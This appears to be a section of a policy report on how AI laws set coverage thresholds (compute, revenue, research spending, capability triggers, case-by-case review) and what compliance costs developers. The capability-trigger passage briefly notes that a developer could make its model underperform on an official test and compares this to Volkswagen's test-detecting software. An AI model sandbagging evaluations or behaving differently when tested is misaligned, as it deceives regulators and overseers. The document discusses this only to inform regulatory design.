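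This difference matters for proposals to replace compute cutoffs with capability cutoffs. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal center define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities, partly to keep the category small. In the example, a start-up could reach the 2026 capability for $0.8 million in 2028 but would still need about $5 million to reach 10^25 operations. A cutoff fixed at that capability would therefore cover small developers sooner than the compute cutoff would. That may be the right result if the capability is dangerous, but it would not keep the category small.

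### What the duties cost

Published estimates mostly cover reporting and testing, which are not the most expensive duties. The best official figure for reporting comes from a Commerce Department rule, proposed under President Biden's executive order, that would have required quarterly reports on large training runs. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California used for lawyers, each company would spend about $33,500 a year.

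Industry groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork burdens are often inaccurate. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work of complying with it. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the lawyers' wage, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At $395 an hour, a contract engineer's rate that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million.

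These are machine-generated guesses, not estimates based on experience running a compliance department, and their wide range is another reason to treat them with caution. They also concern the June 2025 bill, which required outside audits and five years of testing records. Publishing a framework under the amended law should take fewer hours. But the guesses count only staff hours, so they leave out an auditor's fee.

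The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The added cost to developers depends heavily on what they already do. Senator Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made, so these companies were already paying for much of the work, while a newcomer would have to pay for all of it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have cost both groups more. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it would have required yearly audits and, before training began, security protections and a way to shut the model down.

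The most detailed estimate for testing is The Future Society's, which dates from before the EU finished its law. It priced the strictest version then under negotiation, assuming that a team of five would spend three months on extra tests of a model at 10^24 and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
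|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. But its percentages assume that each developer buys all its chips, which brings the investment in a model at 10^25 to €234 million. A start-up that rents the chips for $14 million would spend the equivalent of 7 or 8% of that on the same tests and paperwork. The estimate also leaves out safety testing that the leading developers already did but a newcomer would have to add. From the first row to the last, compute grows a hundredfold while the total cost less than doubles, so the cost is much higher relative to compute for small developers.

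Audits are harder to price, because the first ones under Illinois's law are not due until 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends audits that examine a company's systems and practices and check its safety claims against information that outsiders can't normally see. For example, ten auditors working for three months at $395 an hour would charge about $2 million. If the company's own staff spent as much time answering their questions, the total would be about $4 million. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so one audit may serve several states.

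Security could cost more than everything else. Twenty specialists paid $400,000 each, close to the top salary in The Future Society's estimate, would cost $8 million a year, excluding equipment. A developer that spent millions training a model has its own reasons to protect it from theft, so not all of this cost comes from regulation.

### How the burden varies with size

The table compares a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year with one that spends $50 million. The first two rows use the published estimates, and the last two use the illustrations for audits and security:

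| Duty | Yearly cost | Share of $10 billion | Share of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and publishing a framework and reports | $0.3 million | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| Tests and documentation for one model at 10^25 | About $1 million | 0.01% | 2% |
| Independent audit | $4 million | 0.04% | 8% |
| Security team of 20 | $8 million | 0.08% | 16% |

In practice, the large laboratory would pay more than this. If it released ten models a year trained with more than 10^26 operations, testing and documentation would cost it about $15 million, or 0.15% of its spending. If it needed ten times as many security staff, they would cost 0.8% of its spending, still a twentieth of the small laboratory's share. The small laboratory could save money by renting computing power from a cloud company that already secures its servers well.

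Evidence from other industries suggests that exemptions can change who bears the heaviest burden. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of wages that American firms spend on complying with rules of all kinds. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. If a firm of that size spent 3% of its wages on compliance, the smallest would spend about 2% and the largest about 2.5%.

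To get these figures, the researchers identified which tasks in each occupation involve regulation and matched them with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. In a Cato Institute summary written with Michael Simkovic, they attribute the pattern to many rules exempting small firms and to large firms saving money by giving the work to specialists. Uneven enforcement did not explain it. The figures leave out outside lawyers and don't separately measure the time firms spend learning a new rule, so they may understate the burden on firms that have just become subject to one.

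The closest match in AI is a developer that has just outgrown an exemption. At $500 million in revenue, it would pay about $5.3 million for one model's tests, a framework and an Illinois audit. That is about 1% of its revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to stop a growing company. Without the audit, the cost is about $1.3 million, much less than the $10 million a year assumed in earlier examples. At that lower cost and a profit of 20 cents per dollar of revenue, a developer facing only California's duties would be worse off for crossing the line only if its revenue were between $500 million and about $506.5 million. In the earlier examples, that range extended to $550 million.

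Publishing costs too little to entrench large developers, even under a cutoff that covers a $50 million laboratory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". Testing would burden such a laboratory more, especially if it releases several models a year. Europe already requires testing, and its 10^25 cutoff has no revenue test. The entrenchment argument is strongest for audits and for security beyond what a company would buy anyway. Under a compute cutoff alone, these could cost a small laboratory more than its final training run, which is a good reason to keep a revenue or spending test for both.

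## Designs that limit avoidance and entrenchment

A revenue or spending test can spare small laboratories the cost of audits and security teams, but it also gives richer companies another way to avoid those duties. How easily they can do so depends on how lawmakers combine the tests, how much it costs a company to cross each threshold, what the tests count, and whether a regulator can make exceptions. The table applies five simple rules to five invented developers. A is one of the largest technology companies, B is a specialist with efficient training methods, C is a research laboratory that sells nothing, D is a start-up, and E is a retailer that trained a model for its own stores.

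| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Yearly revenue | $300 billion | $5 billion | None | $40 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly AI research spending | $40 billion | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $10 million | $200 million |
| Rule: 10^25 alone | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Rule: 10^26 alone | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
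| Rule: 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Rule: 10^25 and $500 million in revenue | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Rule: $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

All five rules cover A and exempt D, so the choice of rule matters mainly for B, C and E. The combination in California's upper tier, 10^26 operations and $500 million, exempts all three. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 brings in B, but also E, the retailer, and still misses C.

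A has no practical way to escape the rules on purpose. Getting below 10^26 would mean cutting its training run by two-thirds, which would raise the model's loss by about 6% under the formula used earlier. Getting below $1 billion in research spending would mean cutting that budget by 97.5%. However, a better training method could bring its next model below 10^26 without any sacrifice. B is already below 10^26. To escape the other rules, it would have to cut its training run by almost 90%, its revenue by 90% or its research spending by more than 80%, and any of these would cost it far more than compliance.

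C and E can avoid the rules much more easily. C could avoid the rule based on 10^26 alone by halving its run, which would raise its loss by about 3.5%. It avoids both revenue rules for as long as it sells little. It might also avoid the spending rule by spreading the cost of its chips over several years in its accounts. If $1 billion of its spending went on chips that will last five years, it could count $200 million of that each year and report a total of $700 million. E could halve its run, or license another company's model instead of training one. No rule covers D yet, but under a cutoff of 10^25 alone, it would reach the threshold if it doubled its largest run.

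### Tests joined by "and" or "or"

A rule that joins two thresholds with "or" is harder to avoid than one that joins them with "and", because a company has to stay under both thresholds instead of just one. Suppose a law covered any developer with a training run above 10^26 operations or research spending above $1 billion. It would cover A, B and C. To avoid it, C would have to halve the compute used in its run and also cut or reclassify a third of its research spending.

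The 2022 American chip controls covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits, so Nvidia could avoid them just by slowing the connections between its chips. The 2023 controls covered chips that exceeded any one of their limits. Nvidia still avoided them, but only with a chip whose processing score was about 85% lower than the H100's.

Joining tests with "or" can make a rule too broad, because it covers every company that meets the broadest test. Revenue is therefore a poor alternative to compute, since thousands of companies with sales above $500 million have never trained a large model. AI research spending works better, because few companies outside the industry spend $1 billion on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a version with two spending tests, one for computing and one for all research and development, which lawmakers could join with either "and" or "or".

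California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold to keep its coverage from spreading. Critics had warned that a cutoff of 10^26 operations would reach ordinary companies as computing became cheaper, and a late amendment added the cost test. The version the Legislature passed covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered one was also covered if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

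The bill priced this computing at the average market rate for cloud services at the start of training, so a developer that owned its chips could not claim an unusually low cost. But developers made the estimate themselves. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $140 million at the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, and less than $100 million at any price below about $1.43. Two developers with identical runs could therefore reach different conclusions about whether they had spent more than $100 million if they used different price lists or started a few months apart.

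A California ballot proposal combines tests in a third way. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) would regulate a company that does substantial AI research in the state, controls a sufficiently capable AI system, and meets at least two of these six tests:

- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
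- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products or services
- a training run above 10^26 operations
- more than 500 employees worldwide in AI research, safety or deployment

Of the hypothetical developers, A, B and C would meet at least two of the tests, and D would meet none. E would probably meet at most one, and only if groceries sold with the help of AI count as "AI-enabled products". C would find it very difficult to avoid being covered. It could shrink its training run, but it would still be spending three times the research limit, and it has almost certainly raised more than $1 billion. The capital test counts all the money a company has ever raised, so a company that exceeds the limit can't get back under it.

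This design makes manipulating any single figure much less useful, but it also creates six definitions to argue about. To be covered, a company must also meet the California research requirement, which it does if its main research site is in the state or if at least 100 people there work mainly on frontier AI. C could move its headquarters to Texas, keep 99 researchers in San Francisco and owe nothing.

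### Smaller jumps

Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive to avoid a threshold by attaching less cost to each one. California's SB 53 divides its duties into two tiers, but almost all of the cost begins when revenue passes $500 million. If the heavier duties cost $10 million a year, as in the earlier examples, the legislature could introduce them in four steps of $2.5 million, at $500 million, $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion in revenue. A company that earns 20 cents on every extra dollar would then lose money by crossing the first threshold only if its revenue ended up between $500 million and $512.5 million. A single $10 million step would make that range four times as wide.

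Avoidance would fall by less than this suggests. In the earlier example where profit on extra sales gradually disappears, a $10 million jump in cost deterred companies that would otherwise have grown to as much as $600 million. A $2.5 million jump would deter those heading for up to $550 million. The cost falls by three-quarters but the range only by half, because a company's last few sales earn so little that avoiding even a small cost is worth more. Companies would also have three new thresholds to stop below, though fewer get that far. Banks responded this way when regulators phased in stricter rules by size after 2018, clustering less below the old cutoff and more below the new one.

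A duty that grows steadily with a developer's size avoids a sudden jump at the threshold. An auditor could spend more hours on a larger developer, for example, so that a company just over the line paid for only a brief review. SB 1047 similarly scaled its maximum fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. A developer with a $140 million training run would have risked a fine of up to $14 million for a first violation, while one with a $1.4 billion run would have risked up to $140 million.

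But tiers suit audits and reports better than security, because some safeguards are hard to divide. A developer can't usefully protect a quarter of a model's weights from theft, and a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous because its developer has only reached the second of four tiers.

### Fees and shared testing

A fee is easier to divide among developers than a safeguard. New York will charge large developers for the office that supervises them, but it has not specified how to split the cost. If the office cost $10 million a year and supervised A, B and E, equal shares would be about $3.3 million each. If the shares were proportional to revenue, A would pay about $8.5 million, E $1.4 million and B $140,000. E, the retailer, would then pay ten times as much as B, which does thirty times as much AI research. If the shares were proportional to AI research spending,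 A would pay $8.7 million, B $1.3 million and E only $43,000, which seems closer to the amount of work each would create for the office.

Lower fees help little if most of the cost lies elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug and waives the fee for a small company's first one. The company must still pay for clinical trials, which usually cost far more. Similarly, an AI start-up would gain more from a cheaper way to test its model than from a free filing.

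Developers could share the cost of developing tests. Suppose a good test for biological weapons risk costs $3 million to develop and $50,000 to run on each model. If D had to develop its own, it would spend more than 30% of its $10 million research budget. If 20 developers split the development cost equally, D would pay $200,000 in total, or 2%. The saving matters much less to A, so shared testing narrows the gap between large and small developers without exempting anyone. Developers might train their models to pass a common test, so whoever runs it would have to keep part of it secret and replace it regularly.

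California has begun to build something like this. SB 813, a recent state law, creates state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that developers may choose whether to use them. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, a court may consider the audit but need not treat it as proof of reasonable care. The state has until May 1, 2027 to set the criteria for approving these organizations. Starting in 2029, another law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet independence standards.

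The Governor of California now recommends compulsory independent testing, which would make small developers pay for a service they can currently ignore. If the state approves only a handful of auditors, large developers may book most of the auditors' time. Compulsory testing would be much easier on D if the state paid for shared tests or limited what auditors could charge for small models.

Governments can save developers some work by accepting paperwork prepared under one another's rules. California's SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, allows this for incident reports. If the state's Office of Emergency Services finds a federal reporting rule at least roughly as strict as California's, a developer can follow the federal rule instead. The provision doesn't cover frameworks or risk summaries, which take much more effort to write.

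### Averages over several years

California's revenue test uses revenue from a single calendar year, so a company can avoid it by moving a few sales from December to January. A three-year average would make this harder, because the company would have to move three times as much revenue to lower the average by the same amount.

Bank regulators generally look at four quarters of assets before they apply the rules that begin at $10 billion. Banks still clustered below that line after 2010. Measuring size over a longer period keeps a company from avoiding the rules by dipping below the cutoff for one day, but the company can still avoid them by staying below it.

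France went much further. Since 2020, a firm has had to share profits with its workers only after it has had at least 50 employees for five calendar years in a row. This gives a growing firm plenty of time to prepare, but a firm can also stay exempt indefinitely by falling to 49 in one year out of every five, which is easier than staying at 49 permanently.

Averages also respond too slowly to fast-growing companies, which matter most in AI. Suppose a developer earns $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in three successive years. California's current test would cover it the following January. Under a three-year average, its revenue would count as only $433 million, so it would stay exempt for another year, during which it might earn $2.7 billion. The FRONTIER Act avoids this delay by adding up 36 months of revenue and spending instead of averaging them, and its revenue threshold is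 low enough for one good year to meet it. Another solution would be to cover a company after one year above the cutoff and release it only after three years below. A company would then gain little from a temporary dip in revenue, and a fast-growing one would get no extra delay.

### Affiliates, copies and outside records

A company could split in two to stay below a revenue or spending cutoff, but most AI laws already count affiliates together. Without this rule, a large company can qualify as a small one. In 2020, for example, the U.S. Congress offered pandemic loans to businesses with up to 500 employees but let restaurant chains apply the limit to each location separately. Shake Shack, which had thousands of employees, borrowed $10 million and returned it after public criticism.

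SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which it defines by control. If E bought control of C, E's revenue would count and C would immediately become a large frontier developer, but C would remain exempt if E bought a 30% stake and had no other form of control. Investors therefore have a small reason to stop short of control, and the test does not cover group hirings like Microsoft's deal with Inflection. A broader definition would cover more of these arrangements, but it could also make an independent start-up "large" because a cloud company had invested in it.

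SB 1047 dealt with deliberate avoidance in two ways. Its definition of a "person" included any group of persons acting in concert, which might have reached two companies that jointly trained a model. It also told courts to hold affiliates jointly responsible if they had purposely arranged their corporate structure to limit liability and that structure would otherwise prevent the state from collecting penalties. The second provision requires proving the companies' intent, which is difficult and slow. A rule that adds up affiliates' revenue is less complete but doesn't require a lawsuit.

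A company can also avoid a compute cutoff through distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. If D distilled A's best model, it might get much of the same ability while staying at 5 × 10^24 operations. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the legislature removed this provision in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Restoring it would close an important gap but require a workable definition of a distilled model, since many small models learn partly from text that larger ones produced.

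These definitions help only if a regulator can check the figures. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, ask whether it intended to train one, and keep the records for seven years. Those records would have given regulators a second source for training compute, much as payroll records gave researchers a second source for the size of French firms. The rule would not have produced an independent record for developers that own their clusters, such as A.

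### Cutoffs that move

An indexed cutoff rises or falls according to a formula. Since 2005, the American cutoff for reporting mergers has followed the growth of the economy, rising from $50 million to $134 million without another vote in Congress. This kept small deals from becoming reportable just because prices and incomes rose. But indexing also preserves any mistake in the original figure. If $50 million was too high to catch harmful mergers between dialysis clinics, indexing does not correct that.

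SB 1047 adjusted its $100 million cost test for consumer prices every year. Consumer prices rise while the price of computing falls, so the compute needed to reach the cost test would have grown quickly. At 3% inflation, the test would be set at about $116 million in 2030. That would buy between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations by the end of that year, at the two rates of price decline used earlier. Laboratory C, whose run would cost about $280 million today, could repeat it then for $70 million or less and be exempt.

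This result is useful to a lawmaker who wants to protect small developers, because the test still covers only developers that can spend more than $100 million in today's money on one run. But it moves the threshold in the wrong direction for a lawmaker worried about dangerous models, since better methods make each operation more productive. Because one formula can't serve both purposes, it makes more sense to index the money tests to inflation and let a regulator review the compute figure separately.

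Inflation hardly affects which developers a revenue test covers in a fast-growing industry. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million today is equivalent to about $670 million in ten years. A developer that triples its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $670 million in about three months.

A relative cutoff moves with the size of the largest training run. If a law covered every developer whose largest run was at least a tenth of the biggest so far, A's run of 3 × 10^26 would put the cutoff at 3 × 10^25. The rule would cover A, B and C and exempt the retailer and the start-up, a better result than any of the compute rules in the table gives. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that it would also keep the number of covered models fairly steady.

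Its weakness is that one company's decision changes everyone else's duties. If A trained a new model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the cutoff would rise to 3 × 10^26, and B and C would be exempt although their models would be as dangerous as before. A could also prevent the rise by keeping the run secret. The law could solve part of this problem by covering any run above a tenth of the largest or above a fixed figure, whichever was lower. The fixed figure would need regular review, like any other fixed threshold.

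According to the California Department of Technology, California's review of SB 53 must consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A relative cutoff does badly on all three. For example, a developer that starts a training run in March can't know whether the law will cover it, because that could depend on what its largest rival announces in June.

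The same statute gives the department a good reason to change the revenue test. Its upper tier is meant for "well-resourced frontier developers", and a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year is well-resourced. Adding research spending as an alternative to revenue would fit that purpose without changing the compute figure.

A regulator can act on such findings faster than a legislature. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself to account for better algorithms and hardware. The Institute for Law and AI urged California to have a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to get its updates approved by a nine-member board, with one seat for the AI industry and one for open-source developers. Giving a regulator this power invites lobbying, and those seats would have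 made some of it part of the approval process. But companies also lobby legislatures, as the late increase in California's revenue cutoff showed.

### Presumptions that a developer can contest

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the threshold alone doesn't decide which models are covered. The retailer might rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission might designate a smaller model that D had distilled from A's. A developer therefore gains less by staying at 0.99 × 10^25 in Europe than by staying at 0.99 × 10^26 in California.

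The EU's Digital Markets Act works in much the same way, and the Commission has evidently not treated the numerical thresholds as final. In February 2024, it accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should not face the Act's duties, although both had enough users to trigger the presumption. In April 2024, it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few users to trigger it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption and lost in court that July.

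However, the iMessage decision took about five months and the iPad decision almost eight. An AI developer may have replaced its best model by then. The Commission also has to find a capable small model before designating it, which is difficult if nobody has to report models below the threshold.

Rebuttal favors companies that can pay for it. E can easily afford the tests and lawyers needed to show that its model is good only at managing stock. A start-up with $40 million in revenue might find it cheaper to accept duties it should not have. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the comparison itself, or by publishing test scores below which it will normally accept a rebuttal. Publishing these cutoffs would give developers a reason to score badly, so the regulator would need to run at least some of the tests.

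### Capability triggers

A trigger based on what a model can do would avoid most of the problems with proxies. It would cover a dangerous model from D and exempt a harmless one from E, regardless of their budgets. Representative Nate Moran's federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, takes this approach, which *The Once And Future Fable #5* by thezvi calls "tricky but in theory great".

The main difficulty is that developers know the most about their own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for one. They add that such abilities may appear during training, when testers can judge them least reliably. A developer that does look could still make its model underperform on an official test.

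Volkswagen similarly equipped diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars had the software by the time American regulators exposed it in 2015, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Independent researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars in ordinary driving. AI regulators would need similar freedom to test models in ways that developers could not predict.

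Capability tests also become outdated. The California ballot proposal would create a new independent commission (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) to define the capability threshold. Until the commission acted, a system would qualify if it exceeded 10^26 operations, passed at least three of five professional licensing exams, such as those for law and medicine, or worked on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. Passing such exams was a reasonable sign of frontier ability in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, but much cheaper models can now do the same. The proposal avoids covering every start-up with such a model only because it also requires companies to meet two of the six tests of size.

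Another of its interim rules would require notice when a model improves by at least 20% on one of several common benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Leading models were already scoring around 90% on MMLU before the proposal appeared, so they couldn't improve by 20% because the maximum score is 100%. The proposal does provide for yearly updates, and for a further review within 90 days if AI systems go materially beyond what the current definition covers.

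These problems are less serious if something else triggers the duty to test, as in Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. If research spending above $1 billion also triggered the duty, B would have to test its model whatever result it suspected, so it would gain nothing by not knowing the result. D would still avoid testing, unless the regulator could also order a test when there was evidence of a dangerous ability.

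### Case-by-case decisions

A government can also decide about each model as it appears, without publishing a cutoff. The United States came close to this in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

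Ten days later, the administration used export controls to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

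The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that the executive order has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release so that officials can test its hacking abilities. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

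This approach makes avoidance harder because developers can't aim just below an unpublished threshold, and classified tests are harder to prepare for than public ones. Developer B's model, which escapes every compute cutoff in American law, could still attract attention if it was good at hacking. Officials can also act within days, while California's legislature would need months to change a threshold in SB 53.

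The same secrecy makes planning very hard. A developer can check in advance whether a run will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can't check whether a finished model will fail a classified test. A 30-day delay would hardly matter to A, but a start-up with six months of cash would use up a sixth of it while waiting. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry were yearning for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden had favored.

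Discretion can also favor companies with good connections. The White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to hear an overview of the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that as late as October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. A newcomer could not read the rules that its largest competitors had discussed with the officials who wrote them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

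Some critics suspect that the government used its power to punish Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and connects the order to a long dispute over military use of Claude. OpenAI's wait for approval suggests that Anthropic was not the only target, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials held both companies to the same standard. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) makes the broader legal objection that the executive order relies on wide discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

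Secrecy doesn't fully prevent avoidance either. The framework reportedly excludes open models, so a developer could escape review by letting anyone download its model. If the model was dangerous, nobody could recall the copies. The California ballot proposal also excludes open-weight models from its main category, but it requires an assessment before a developer releases the weights.

Regulators' discretion can be public and limited. The Atlantic Council analysis would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that works under public agreements, lead model testing. The ballot proposal would let its commission tighten the capability threshold immediately in an emergency, but the public could comment within 30 days. The change would expire after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal process. Companies could challenge the definition in court, and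 any newly covered company would have 90 days to comply. A regulator with these powers could respond to a model like B's almost as quickly as the White House did to Anthropic's, under rules that both A and D could read.
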